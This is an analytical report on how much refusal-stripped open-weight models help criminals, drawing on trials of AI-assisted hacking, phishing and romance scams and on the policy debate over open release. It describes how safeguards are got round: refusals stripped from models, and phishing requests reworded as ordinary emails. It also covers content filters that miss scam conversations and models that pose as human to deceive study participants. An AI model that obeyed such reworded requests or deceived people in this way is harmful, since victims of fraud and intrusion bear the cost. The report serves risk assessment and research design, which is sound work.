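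Court cases could fill some of the gap. The Taiwanese investigation began with a quarrel between an undertaker and a bereaved family in September 2026, not with an AI company's alert. If police who seize computers in ordinary fraud cases consistently recorded which models they found and whether the offender had used them, those records would be more useful than another list of banned accounts.

### Abusive images are the exception

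Investigators have much better evidence of the use of altered open models in image-based sexual abuse. Image models have different safeguards from chatbots, so altered ones are not strictly refusal-stripped, but offenders can alter them just as freely.

In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, reported that offenders mostly used open image models on their own computers. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model, to make thousands of illegal images of children. In such cases the model produces the illegal material itself, whereas in most hacking cases it helped with one part of the work.

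IWF analysts found 3,440 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. Better searching may explain some of this 260-fold rise, but it can hardly explain all of it. The count includes videos made with any kind of model, so it does not show what share is due to open ones.

The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which receives companies' reports of suspected abuse, recorded more than a million reports linked to AI in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024. The vast majority came from Amazon, which had found suspected material in data it had collected to train AI. Amazon's reports are not evidence that anyone used AI to make an image.

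Adults are targets too. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants designed to produce pictures of particular people, 96 per cent of them women. Users had downloaded the variants nearly 15 million times. Many were intended for making sexual images without consent. Download counts have the same weaknesses as evidence here as they do for chatbots, but a variant made to depict one real person has far fewer innocent uses than a general model that rarely refuses.

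Marginal uplift is probably large for these offences, because most closed services try to block such requests and making a convincing fake by older methods took skill and time. Closed services do not always block them, however. In January 2026, users of Grok, which is built into the social network X, made so many sexualised pictures of real people that regulators in several countries opened investigations. X then restricted the feature, which it could not have done if people had been running the model on their own computers.

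The evidence also differs for a practical reason. Possessing child sexual abuse images is itself a crime, so police seize the computers and may find the model along with the images it made. A fraud investigator who has the bank records and the victim's messages has little reason to ask which model wrote the messages.

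## Controlled trials of AI help with hacking and fraud

Unlike attack records, controlled trials can estimate what people would have managed without AI. In the main hacking trial, the chatbots of 2025 helped so little that the effect could have been chance, but AI agents have since solved the same challenges almost unaided. In fraud experiments, AI wrote persuasive messages and refusals did little to prevent it. None of these studies compared a refusal-stripped open model with a jailbroken closed one, so they don't measure how much extra help criminals get from stripping refusals.

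### RAND's trial of chatbots

The UK's AISI commissioned RAND to measure how much AI helps people with limited hacking skills. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues gave 157 participants three attack chains, each a series of tasks that make up a complete attack on a practice system. Half could use closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Participants used the models as chatbots, which could explain a step or write code, but they had to carry out each step themselves.

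Access to AI generally had no statistically significant effect on whether people completed a chain. Almost no one completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with a technical background.

Chance could easily produce differences like these, but a trial of this size would also miss quite large effects. The number of people it needs in each group is roughly:

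> people per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ is the rate with it. The figure of 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of a 5 per cent risk of mistaking chance for an effect and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. The table assumes, for illustration, that 30 per cent of people succeed without AI.

| People in each group | Smallest gain the trial would usually detect |
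|---|---|
| 39 (one skill level, if it made up half of RAND's participants) | About 30 points |
| 78 (all of RAND's participants) | About 22 points |
| 112 | 18 points |
| 1,374 | 5 points |

With 39 novices in each group, an 18-point gain would have a 95 per cent interval from about −3 to +39 points, so AI could have no effect or could more than double the novices' success rate. The 13-point difference between the gains of novices and technical participants is even less certain, with a margin of about 31 points either way, so the trial is weak evidence that novices gain more.

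Because so few people finished, partial progress is more informative than completion rates. AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain, which RAND calls "onboarding" uplift and attributes to a mix of basic skills and motivation. This could increase the number of new attempts, because beginners who would have given up in the first hour might carry on.

Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but neither difference was statistically significant. Because the comparison excludes people who didn't finish, it would understate the time AI saves if AI helped some slower people finish.

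Half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40 per cent of those (16 people, or about a fifth of the AI group) needed three or more follow-up requests. A refusal-stripped model would have saved them this trouble. It is unclear whether refusals stopped anyone from finishing. Comparing participants who met refusals with those who did not would be misleading, because people who get further into an attack have more reason to ask for things that a model refuses. The best open models of the time trailed the closed ones by several months, so participants using a refusal-stripped model would have met fewer refusals but received somewhat worse answers.

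### Agents solve the same challenges

In June 2026, RAND published a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, in which Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic program that lets a model run commands itself. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and the researchers intervened only a little, to deal with stalled processes. In the original trial, people with chatbots had almost never solved the harder challenges in eight hours.

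This is strong evidence that AI has become more capable, but it isn't a trial of people. It had no new participants and no comparison group, and the people running the program already knew the challenges. A novice would have to install the program, decide what to ask for and notice when something had gone wrong. RAND accepts that some non-technical users may still find the installation daunting, but adds that a chatbot can help. The models were both newer and able to act on their own, so the results don't show how much each change contributed.

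In one case, a model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the same target. Attacking an untouched system would probably have cost a little more. RAND points out that real attackers could also benefit from systems that someone else has already broken into.

Any human trial goes out of date quickly because AI models are improving so fast. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks leading models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from eight months in its November estimate. At that rate, the length would have grown almost fourfold (2^(9/4.7) ≈ 3.8) between August 2025, when the trial's models were at the frontier, and May 2026, when RAND published the results.

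Claude Code used two closed models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. CAISI has since found that GLM-5.2, an open model, matches Opus 4.6 in hacking, and GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking tasks. An offender with a rented server could therefore probably solve RAND's challenges now with an open model, without stripping its refusals, though RAND has not tested this. Claude's refusals did not prevent it from solving the challenges either, so stripping adds little on practice systems of this kind. It might make more difference to a request to attack a real hospital.

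### An open model and a hacking contest

Meta had already tested an open-weight model, Llama 3 405B, in a human trial reported in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024). In the trial, 62 Meta employees, half of them experts and half novices, worked on hacking challenges for an hour without AI and then for an hour with the model. Completion rates did not rise significantly compared with using a search engine, and novices benefited only marginally.

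Everyone used the model second, so practice or tiredness could have created a false effect or hidden a real one. The trial could also detect only large effects. Meta published the result when it released the model, which gave it an interest in finding little risk. The trial is still relevant because it tested a model that anyone could download. But its baseline was a search engine, so it could not show whether the open model helped more than a closed one would.

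Hack The Box's NeuroGrid hacking contest provides a much larger sample. The company found that 87 of 120 active teams using AI agents (73 per cent) solved at least one challenge, compared with 441 of 958 human-only teams (46 per cent). Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* suggests that this may be the largest controlled dataset of its kind. But teams chose whether to enter with AI, and those able to set up an agent may already have been more skilled or more committed.

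*Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the AI teams' advantage in solving the contest's challenges was 3.2 times overall but 1.7 times among the top 5 per cent, which fits the idea that AI narrows gaps in skill. However, weaker teams with AI were 12.5 per cent slower than comparable teams without it, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops. RAND's novices, by contrast, seemed to get faster with AI.

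### Phishing emails

Phishing is easier to test than hacking because researchers can send harmless emails and count clicks. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023) found that people clicked on 19 to 28 per cent of generic phishing emails, 30 to 44 per cent of emails written by GPT, and 69 to 79 per cent of emails written by hand with an expert method.

A year later, AI had apparently caught up with experts. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people, mainly through universities, and randomly assigned them to four groups of about 25. A tool based on GPT-4o searched the web for information about each person in the AI groups, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used that information to write each person an individual email.

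| Email | Personalisation | Share who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted spam (control) | Slight | 12% |
| Written by human experts | One email, suited to students and researchers | 54% |
| Written by AI | Individual | 54% |
| Written by AI, with human corrections | Individual | 56% |

The AI emails did 4.5 times as well as the control, but the control was weak. The researchers made it by taking spam from their own inboxes and toning it down until email programs would accept it. Changing the story in a phishing email can greatly change the result, even without AI. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of phishing experiments, describes an experiment with 7,225 students in which an email with a threat about course registration got clicks from 37.3 per cent of recipients, compared with an average of 13.3 per cent across all the emails.

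The experts' email is a better baseline, and the AI did not beat it. With groups this small, the margin of error on the difference is about 28 points either way, so the AI could have been considerably better or worse.

The AI's clearer advantage was in saving labour. The researchers timed themselves on four targets and took an average of 34 minutes to research each person and write an email. The automated version cost about four cents per target. For 100 targets, that is 57 hours of work compared with $4. But this comparison overstates the AI's advantage, because the experts got the same click rate by writing one email for a whole group. Automating individual research saves the most labour when the targets have little in common.

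Cheap emails would increase harm mostly by adding new attempts, not by making each one more successful. The result also depends on the model. The criminal chatbots that Lin and colleagues tested in 2023 wrote emails that people recognised as phishing slightly more often than older phishing emails.

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve of them (11 per cent) clicked on a link. The study had no human-written emails for comparison, so it could not measure how much AI raised the click rate. The volunteers also knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful than usual.

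Eight of the 91 emails from Meta's models succeeded, as did 3 of the 83 from Grok and 1 of the 22 from Claude. None of the 40 from DeepSeek or the 33 from GPT succeeded. Meta and DeepSeek both release open-weight models, so these results aren't evidence that open models as a group are better or worse at phishing. The stories in the emails may explain some of the differences, and with 12 successes in total, some are probably due to chance.

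### A week of conversation with an AI

Romance scams take much longer than email phishing because the fraudster has to build trust before asking for money. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could build that trust. They told 22 people to expect a week of messaging with two partners, but did not mention that one was an AI. The AI ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with GPT-4o for summaries and as a backup. The software around it added typing errors, delays and a daily schedule. The human partners had six hours of training and instructions similar to the AI's, based on real scammers' playbooks.

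Participants trusted the AI more than their human partners on an overall scale (p = 0.007) and sent it 70 to 80 per cent of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. About 10 participants (46 per cent) did so when the AI asked, compared with about 4 (18 per cent) when the human asked.

The comparison was not entirely even. The AI recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle app, with different reasons for installing it, so some people may have just preferred one app. The human partners were university staff taking part as one of their work duties. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that these staff lacked a real scammer's months of practice and the desperation of people whom gangs force to run scams. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled also dropped out, although the researchers report that none left because of distress.

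The experiment still makes it plausible that AI could replace much of the labour in a scam. Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, many of them trafficking victims. In one operation of about 300 people, 87 per cent of the staff found victims and built trust with them, mostly by text. Senior staff then handled the fraudulent investment. The interviewees knew of no operation that had fully automated trust-building, and they said trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model.

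### Would refusals have stopped these frauds?

Refusals made almost no difference to the messages in these experiments. In the 2024 phishing study, most models declined to write a "phishing email" but agreed when the researchers described it as an ordinary email, and they never refused to research a target. Heiding and colleagues point out that a good phishing email may differ from a legitimate one only in the sender's intent.

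Heiding and Lermen put 240 requests for scam messages to six models. Claude and GPT-5 helped least, but each of the other four complied at least 70 per cent of the time with at least one type of request. Those four included unaltered versions of two open-weight models, Llama 4 and a DeepSeek model. Meta's chatbot also wrote a phishing email when the request openly stated that the aim was to scam people.

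Romance scams give a model even less to refuse, because most of the conversation is friendly. When told to pose as human, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models did so in every test, even when the user asked directly. Gressel and colleagues also ran three companies' content filters on 250 invented romance-scam conversations, and none correctly identified any of them. But one of the filters, Meta's Llama Guard, flagged 98 per cent of invented tax scams, which relied on urgency and threats. Safeguards may therefore do more to hinder cruder frauds, and stripping out refusals might help somebody who wanted to write threats or sexual messages.

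Scammers can write most fraudulent text as privately with an unaltered open model as with a stripped one. Organised scammers may not have wanted that privacy. From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI, and all of them said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Their managers told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance, although that would be a much weaker objection to a model running on the gang's own computer.

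### What a laboratory leaves out

These studies counted a phishing email as successful if the recipient clicked, and a hack as successful if it solved a puzzle. An offender needs to get much further. One of the older volunteers who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, told Heiding and Lermen that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction. Even a persuasive email causes no financial loss if the bank blocks the payment.

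Suppose, as an invented example, that one in 50 people who click goes on to lose money. If AI raised an email's click rate from 12 to 54 per cent, the share of recipients who lose money would rise from 0.24 to 1.08 per cent. Both rates would be 4.5 times as high, but the share losing money would rise by less than 1 percentage point, compared with 42 for the click rate. This assumes that people who click on either email are equally likely to pay.

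An offender also has to get the money out. In the scam operations that Gressel and colleagues studied, managers kept this work for experienced staff because a mistake could waste weeks of preparation. Neither RAND study tested anything comparable.

Real targets also have defenders. RAND's practice systems did nothing to stop an attack, and Sperisen and colleagues recommend that future tests include people who can detect an intruder and respond. In the 2024 phishing study, researchers sent emails in small batches to avoid spam filters, which would not work for a campaign of a million emails. Defenders can use AI too, but how much it helps them is hard to judge from its success at repairing software. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) points out that a repair may stop the original attack but fail against a later one. That study tests agents working alone, so it doesn't show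 how much AI helps human attackers or defenders.

Differences in persistence between a trial and real crime could make the trial understate or overstate uplift. A criminal can work on the same target for months, ask for help on a forum and abandon a victim who seems suspicious, while RAND's participants had eight hours. But participants have promised to take part, and researchers often pay them, whereas somebody at home might close the program after the first error. The romance study asked people to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, so it could not measure how many would have ignored the first message.

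Trial participants also have no reason to fear arrest. Offenders have to worry about payment records, exposed servers and accomplices who might talk, which may keep some capable people out of crime. A private model removes one source of evidence, but these other risks remain. Fear of arrest is probably a weak deterrent for organised scammers abroad, since Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that police catch fewer than 0.05 per cent of the people behind romance scams. It may be a much stronger deterrent for a teenager using their parents' internet connection.

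### The missing trial

The simplest hacking trial that could measure the marginal uplift from stripped models has four groups.

| Group | Tools |
|---|---|
| A | Internet search and ready-made public tools, no AI |
| B | A leading closed model, with attempts at jailbreaking allowed |
| C | An open model with its refusals intact |
| D | The same open model with its refusals stripped |

Group D's success rate minus group C's would measure the effect of stripping. D minus B would compare the stripped model with a jailbroken closed one, and D minus A would measure how much the stripped model helps compared with no AI. The groups with AI should all use the same agent software, because otherwise a difference between programs could be mistaken for a difference between models. Ideally, researchers would repeat the trial with a stripped model small enough to run on a novice's gaming computer.

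AI companies have already tried parts of this design in biology. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 trial in which Anthropic tested both an ordinary version of Claude 3 and a "helpful-only" one, trained without refusals. The trial involved 30 experts in three groups and found no significant uplift. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company compared its own open model with another, Kimi K3, and hid the models' names from the 20 participants. It found no significant difference, but with so few people it could have detected only a very large one. Hiding the names is worth copying because it reduces the influence of participants' expectations, though participants would still recognize some of the models by their refusals.

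Two larger biology trials show how to run such a study and why the choice of task matters. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory. Four of the 77 with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent), although the AI group got further through most of the steps. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the people judging success did not know who had used AI. The models ran without safety classifiers, which are separate filters on requests and answers, but removing these filters does not remove the refusals trained into a model.

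*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on written and computer-based problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed despite safeguards. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them. Poor results in a hacking trial could come from the person, the model or the way they work together, so the trial should also test each model without a participant.

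The participants should include novices and people with some technical training, with enough of each to analyse separately. If 30 per cent of group C succeeded, detecting a rise of 10 points in group D would take about 354 people per group, or 1,416 for each skill level. Detecting a rise of 20 points would take about 91 per group. Researchers could use fewer people if each attempted several challenges with different tools, in a random order to avoid the problem with Meta's trial. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for biology and chemistry tests, recommends stating plainly what a small sample cannot show. It also warns that bonuses can greatly affect performance and may tempt people to use tools their group is not allowed.

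The main outcome should be whether participants complete an attack on a defended practice network before the defenders stop it. If the challenges were as easy for agents as RAND's have become, every group with an agent could score close to 100 per cent and the trial would find no difference between the models. Researchers should also record time, cost, refusals, follow-up requests and, where participants are free to leave, when they give up. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that learning how AI helps can be more useful than a significance test, and these records would allow researchers to study how it helps.

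A fraud trial could give the same four sets of tools to people writing messages to be sent to consenting volunteers. It should record what recipients do, whereas *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) surveyed people on whether they would open a link. Refusals hardly affected such text in earlier experiments, so the difference between groups C and D would probably be small. Measuring the time and money needed for each usable message might be more informative.

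Ethics would limit these trials. The hacking would have to take place on an isolated network, and the stripped model would have to stay on the researchers' machines so that nobody could take a copy. The closed model's developer would need to agree not to ban participants, which would remove a risk that offenders face. Fraud researchers could ask people to click a link or install something harmless, but could not take their money. They would need approval for any deception and would have to explain it afterwards. Gressel and colleagues did both, and also checked conversations twice a day for signs of distress and withheld the code for their AI partner.

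Researchers could not test whether access to a stripped model leads people to commit crimes, or ask participants to make abusive images of children or of people who had not consented. Even a large trial would therefore not measure how much stripped models contribute to either.

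## What arguments over open release assume, set against the evidence

Companies decide whether to publish a model's weights, and governments decide whether to let them, without a trial showing how much refusal-stripped models help criminals. In the absence of that evidence, opponents of open release often assume that offenders will use whatever they can download, while supporters often assume that offenders already have something just as good.

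### The marginal-risk argument

Kapoor and colleagues argued in February 2024 that most warnings about open models did not compare them with other tools, though they did not claim that open models are harmless. They set out six steps for a full assessment and checked seven studies of misuse against those steps, on subjects from voice-cloning scams to biological weapons, and found six of the studies incomplete.

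They then worked through two risks themselves and came to opposite conclusions.

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, from individuals to states | Individuals and online groups |
| Risk without open models | Free tools for finding flaws already existed | Photo editing and face-swapping already existed; one bot made more than 100,000 images |
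| Existing defences | Layers of security, rewards for reporting flaws | Takedowns by online platforms |
| Evidence of extra risk | No known successful use by offenders | Many real cases, with models tuned to depict one person |
| Ease of defence | Defenders can run the same tools on their own systems | Hard, because the models can run on a phone |
| Main assumption | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | People go on misusing models already released |
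| Marginal risk in 2024 | Low | Considerable |

The tens of thousands of downloadable model variants made to depict real people suggest that the conclusion about images still holds. The conclusion about hacking needs to be reconsidered because offenders have since used open models successfully. BOSSAI's operator used refusal-stripped models to look for weaknesses and break into systems, and in a researcher's test GLM-5.3 turned Firefox's security fixes into working attacks. The marginal risk could still be low, since closed models can do similar work and defenders can use both open and closed models. But the 2024 conclusion also relied on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence, which is much less certain now.

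Even a complete assessment would not settle whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not compare the extra risk with the benefits, include what society loses when a developer keeps a model closed, or cover unforeseen dangers.

### US policy, then and now

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA, 2024), a US Commerce Department agency, advised the White House on open model weights. It considered restricting them and accepting or promoting them, but recommended monitoring them while preparing to respond, with no restrictions "at this time". Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes part of the reasoning, that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult". The advice covered the systems available in 2024, so it gives little guidance on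 GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1, which are far more capable.

US policy in late 2026 puts more pressure on closed models than on open ones. In June President Trump signed an order that lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before release. In August the White House showed AI companies a voluntary framework for this testing. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports, based on three people's accounts, that the framework would exempt open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that an open model could still face review later if its abilities improved sharply.

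Reports of the exemption rely on unnamed sources because the government has kept the framework private. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported this secrecy in September, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers. Washington had not banned Chinese open models by mid-October. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) instead describes support for American competitors and limits on government purchases, which do not stop a fraudster from downloading a Chinese model.

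Exempting open models makes sense if the danger comes from the most capable models, because those are closed. The case is weaker if the main concern is control after release, since a company can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous but cannot recall an open one.

### Warnings about removable safeguards

Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations, but write that developers should not release open weights without first assessing the risks. They want more tests than for closed models, because other people can retrain an open model and remove its protections. They also point out that nobody has settled who is responsible when someone modifies an open model and uses it to do harm.

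George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in Barcelona in November 2026 that "frontier capability is available to anyone, regardless of intent, with no guardrails". Stokel-Walker, who reported the remark, also quotes Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey. Woodward accepts that determined criminals could strip the refusals from a model themselves, but sees a difference between that and offering stripped models to everybody.

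Kurtz is right that the gap in ability has become small. "Anyone" is an exaggeration, because the best open models need a rented server or a very unusual desktop. His company, CrowdStrike, also sells protection against the attacks he describes. Stokel-Walker supports the warning with Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 built a working exploit for known browser flaws in 12 per cent of attempts. An offender with a private copy can keep trying unobserved. If each attempt were independent, ten attempts would produce at least one success 72 per cent of the time (1 − 0.88¹⁰). The true figure is probably lower, since a model that fails on one flaw is likely to fail on it again.

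### The case for open models

Supporters mostly defend open weights in general, and many of the benefits do not depend on removing refusals. An open model keeps confidential records private and, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, lets scientists repeat an experiment on exactly the same system years later, whereas companies regularly retire closed models. Open models also let more people decide what an AI should and should not do, and a single fault does less damage if fewer products depend on the same model.

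These benefits are limited, because releasing weights alone does not disclose a model's training data, and open models do little to reduce a few companies' control over AI chips.

An episode in June 2026 supports both sides. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. The shutdown supports the case for closed models by showing that a company can withdraw them if they are misused, but it also gave customers who relied on them good reason to want their own copies.

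Stripped models need a defence separate from the general case for open release. Kapoor and colleagues cite researchers who simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech, and needed a model without safety filters. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports that Woodward accepts that unrestricted models help security professionals investigate flaws. It also reports a claim by Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the tool that automated stripping, that most demand comes from legitimate research. Uploaders' descriptions suggest that far more demand comes from people who want erotic role-play than from researchers, which fits his claim poorly but is not evidence of crime.

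Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits of stripped models do not justify the risks. Security testers have an alternative in AI companies' programmes for vetted teams, but these don't help a small firm that fails the vetting, or one that has promised its clients to keep their data on its own machines.

Hughes and colleagues argue that talk of extreme danger from AI makes AI companies' products seem more important and encourages rules that only large, established companies can meet. Developers of closed models compete with open ones, so their warnings deserve this scrutiny, but independent tests support several of them.

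### Are refusals easy to remove?

Yes, and most people need not even do it themselves, because others publish the results.

However, intact refusals would have prevented less than this suggests, because unaltered open models already answer some harmful requests and fraudsters seldom need to make an openly harmful one. Removing refusals matters most when the request is plainly criminal, as it was for BOSSAI's operator. Opponents of open release are right that refusals can be removed, but this alone doesn't justify so broad a conclusion. For difficult hacking, the stronger argument against release is based on the model's underlying capabilities.

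### Will offenders adopt stripped models?

Some offenders have already adopted refusal-stripped models, but the claim that many have is much harder to defend, because Hughes and colleagues found that offenders mostly adopt mainstream products. Low-skilled offenders also get less from AI coding tools than from ready-made scripts, so they have little reason to look for a stripped model.

People who expect wider adoption can reply that it is still early. Drawing on studies of innovation, Hughes and colleagues write that people usually take up a new technology slowly and piecemeal, with many failures, until somebody finds a use that others can copy. By that account, a few years of light use would be normal even for a tool that later became common.

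Easier access could speed this up. 10a Labs found 110 programs that mention a connection to Telegram, many of which turn a stripped model into a contact that users can message. Those users don't have to install anything or know which model they're using, and they would barely show up in download counts.

### Do stripped models add much to the alternatives?

Stripped models probably help very little with ordinary fraud, where refusals hardly get in the way, and most with making abusive images. Hacking falls between the two. At least two operators turned to uncensored models after other models had refused, but people in similar positions got closed models to cooperate by telling a simple lie.

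Subtracting everything that jailbroken closed models offer may understate what open models as a whole contribute, since some jailbreaks might not exist without open release. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers may be able to use an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Searching for these weaknesses on the closed model itself would be harder, because the developer controls and monitors access. This does not affect the estimate for a single new open model, because the jailbreaks are already in circulation.

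### Do safeguards on closed models hold offenders back?

Forum users complain that safeguards make closed models harder to misuse. Opponents of open release can argue that if the safeguards work, a capable stripped model removes a real obstacle. Supporters can argue that if offenders keep using closed models despite the safeguards, open models have so far been poor substitutes.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a closed model that never refused would be worth $100 a month to an offender. Refusals, failed jailbreaks and lost accounts reduce that to $80. A free stripped model has none of these problems, but it is less capable and worth only $60 to him, so he stays with the closed model.

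| Situation | Value of closed model, after the trouble | Value of stripped model | What the stripped model adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripped model well behind | $80 | $60 | Nothing |
| Stripped model nearly as good | $80 | $90 | $10 |
| Nearly as good, and closed safeguards twice as troublesome | $60 | $90 | $30 |

His preference in the first row shows that the difference in quality matters more to him than the trouble safeguards cause, not that safeguards are useless. As open models improve and that difference shrinks, the same amount of trouble becomes enough to make him switch.

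In the last row, doubling the trouble costs him nothing because he has already switched to the stripped model. It would have cost him $20 if there were no stripped model. Better safeguards on closed models therefore increase the marginal uplift from stripped ones, even if the stripped ones stay the same.

Offenders would switch from closed to open models at different points, starting with those whose requests are hardest to disguise or who most fear leaving records. Anyone who cites offenders' current preference for closed models as a reason not to worry about open release is relying on a quality gap that has been shrinking. Anyone who cites offenders' complaints as a reason to worry has to explain why so many keep using the products they complain about.

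### Does the lag give defenders time?

Open models trail closed ones by two months to a year. In that time, companies can use the best closed models to find flaws before offenders have an open model that can do the same. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, describes two programmes built on this idea, Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, which give selected partners early access to models that are especially good at hacking. In July 2026 the White House also set up a clearinghouse with private companies to deal with software flaws.

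The extra time helps defenders only if they use it. Large software companies can repair a flaw in weeks, but the repair protects only customers who install it. Someone who has left a default password in place for years will hardly be safer after another six months. Extra time also does little against fraud, which has no single flaw to repair, although banks could use it to improve payment checks.

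The lag could also disappear suddenly if someone stole a closed model's weights. Bengio and colleagues warn that thieves could then remove the model's safeguards, as people do with open models. They knew of no publicly documented theft as of December 2025, but report that security at AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers.

### Does harm seen today predict harm tomorrow?

Hughes and colleagues describe two possible futures for cybercrime. In the milder one, "vibercrime", chatbots make cybercrime easier to start but leave the trade organised much as before. In the more serious one, sellers package an entire operation as a "crime gang in a box" that one person can run. BOSSAI looks like a crude attempt at such a package, but the evidence Hughes and colleagues gathered suggested something closer to vibercrime.

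The modest harm recorded so far is a fair guide to what offenders did with the models of 2023 to 2025, but it is much less reliable for predicting what they will do with newer ones. For example, RAND's finding that chatbots gave would-be hackers little help was out of date within months.

Predicting harm from a model's abilities alone would be just as mistaken. People warned about criminal chatbots in 2023, when most were bad products with few customers.

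### A release that cannot be undone

This uncertainty matters more because developers cannot take back weights they have published. A company that withholds a harmless model can still release it later, so society misses its benefits only for a while. But a dangerous model, once released, stays available for as long as anybody keeps a copy.

A finding that weaker models do little harm does not settle the case for stronger ones, or even for the model that researchers tested. People keep writing better software around the same weights, so a model that looked harmless as a chatbot might later work well as an agent. NTIA acknowledged part of this problem in 2024, when it wrote that evidence that would justify restrictions might appear only after models with the dangerous abilities had been released.

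Waiting is worthwhile only if the developer learns something from it. In an invented example, a model has a 10 per cent chance of doing $1 billion more harm than good, and a six-month delay costs $50 million in lost benefits. If testing during the delay would certainly reveal the danger, waiting avoids an expected loss of $100 million, twice what the delay costs. If the tests would catch the danger only half the time, waiting avoids an expected loss of $50 million and just breaks even. Poor tests therefore weaken the case for a short delay without making the release any safer.

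Irreversibility also matters less once somebody else has released an equally capable model, because holding back a second one protects hardly anyone. Every developer can use this argument, however, and Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up. If each of ten successive releases made offenders 5 per cent more effective than the one before, every developer could truthfully call its own contribution small, but together the releases would make offenders 63 per cent more effective (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

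### How Hugging Face applies its rules

After a model is released, only hosting sites can still act. Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A stripped model could do some of these things, but it is often unclear whether it was designed to do them.

In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a stripped version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1 and another stripped GLM-5.3, which supposedly refused only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests and which users could download after accepting conditions. The makers of another version claimed to have tested its ability to write ransomware and programs that record what a victim types. Hugging Face did not explain why it removed one model and left the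 others.

Judging by these cases, an uploader may be able to avoid removal by choosing a less conspicuous name. The model would be no safer, and stripped models would be harder to count, since most counts depend on labels.

Hugging Face has acted faster when the problem was easier to prove. Dobler (2026), in *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware*, reports that it blocked five models that carried hidden commands for malware. Others can check whether a file contains malware, but not what its uploader intended. The company also has direct experience of the threat, having confirmed in July that an AI agent had attacked it (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'*).

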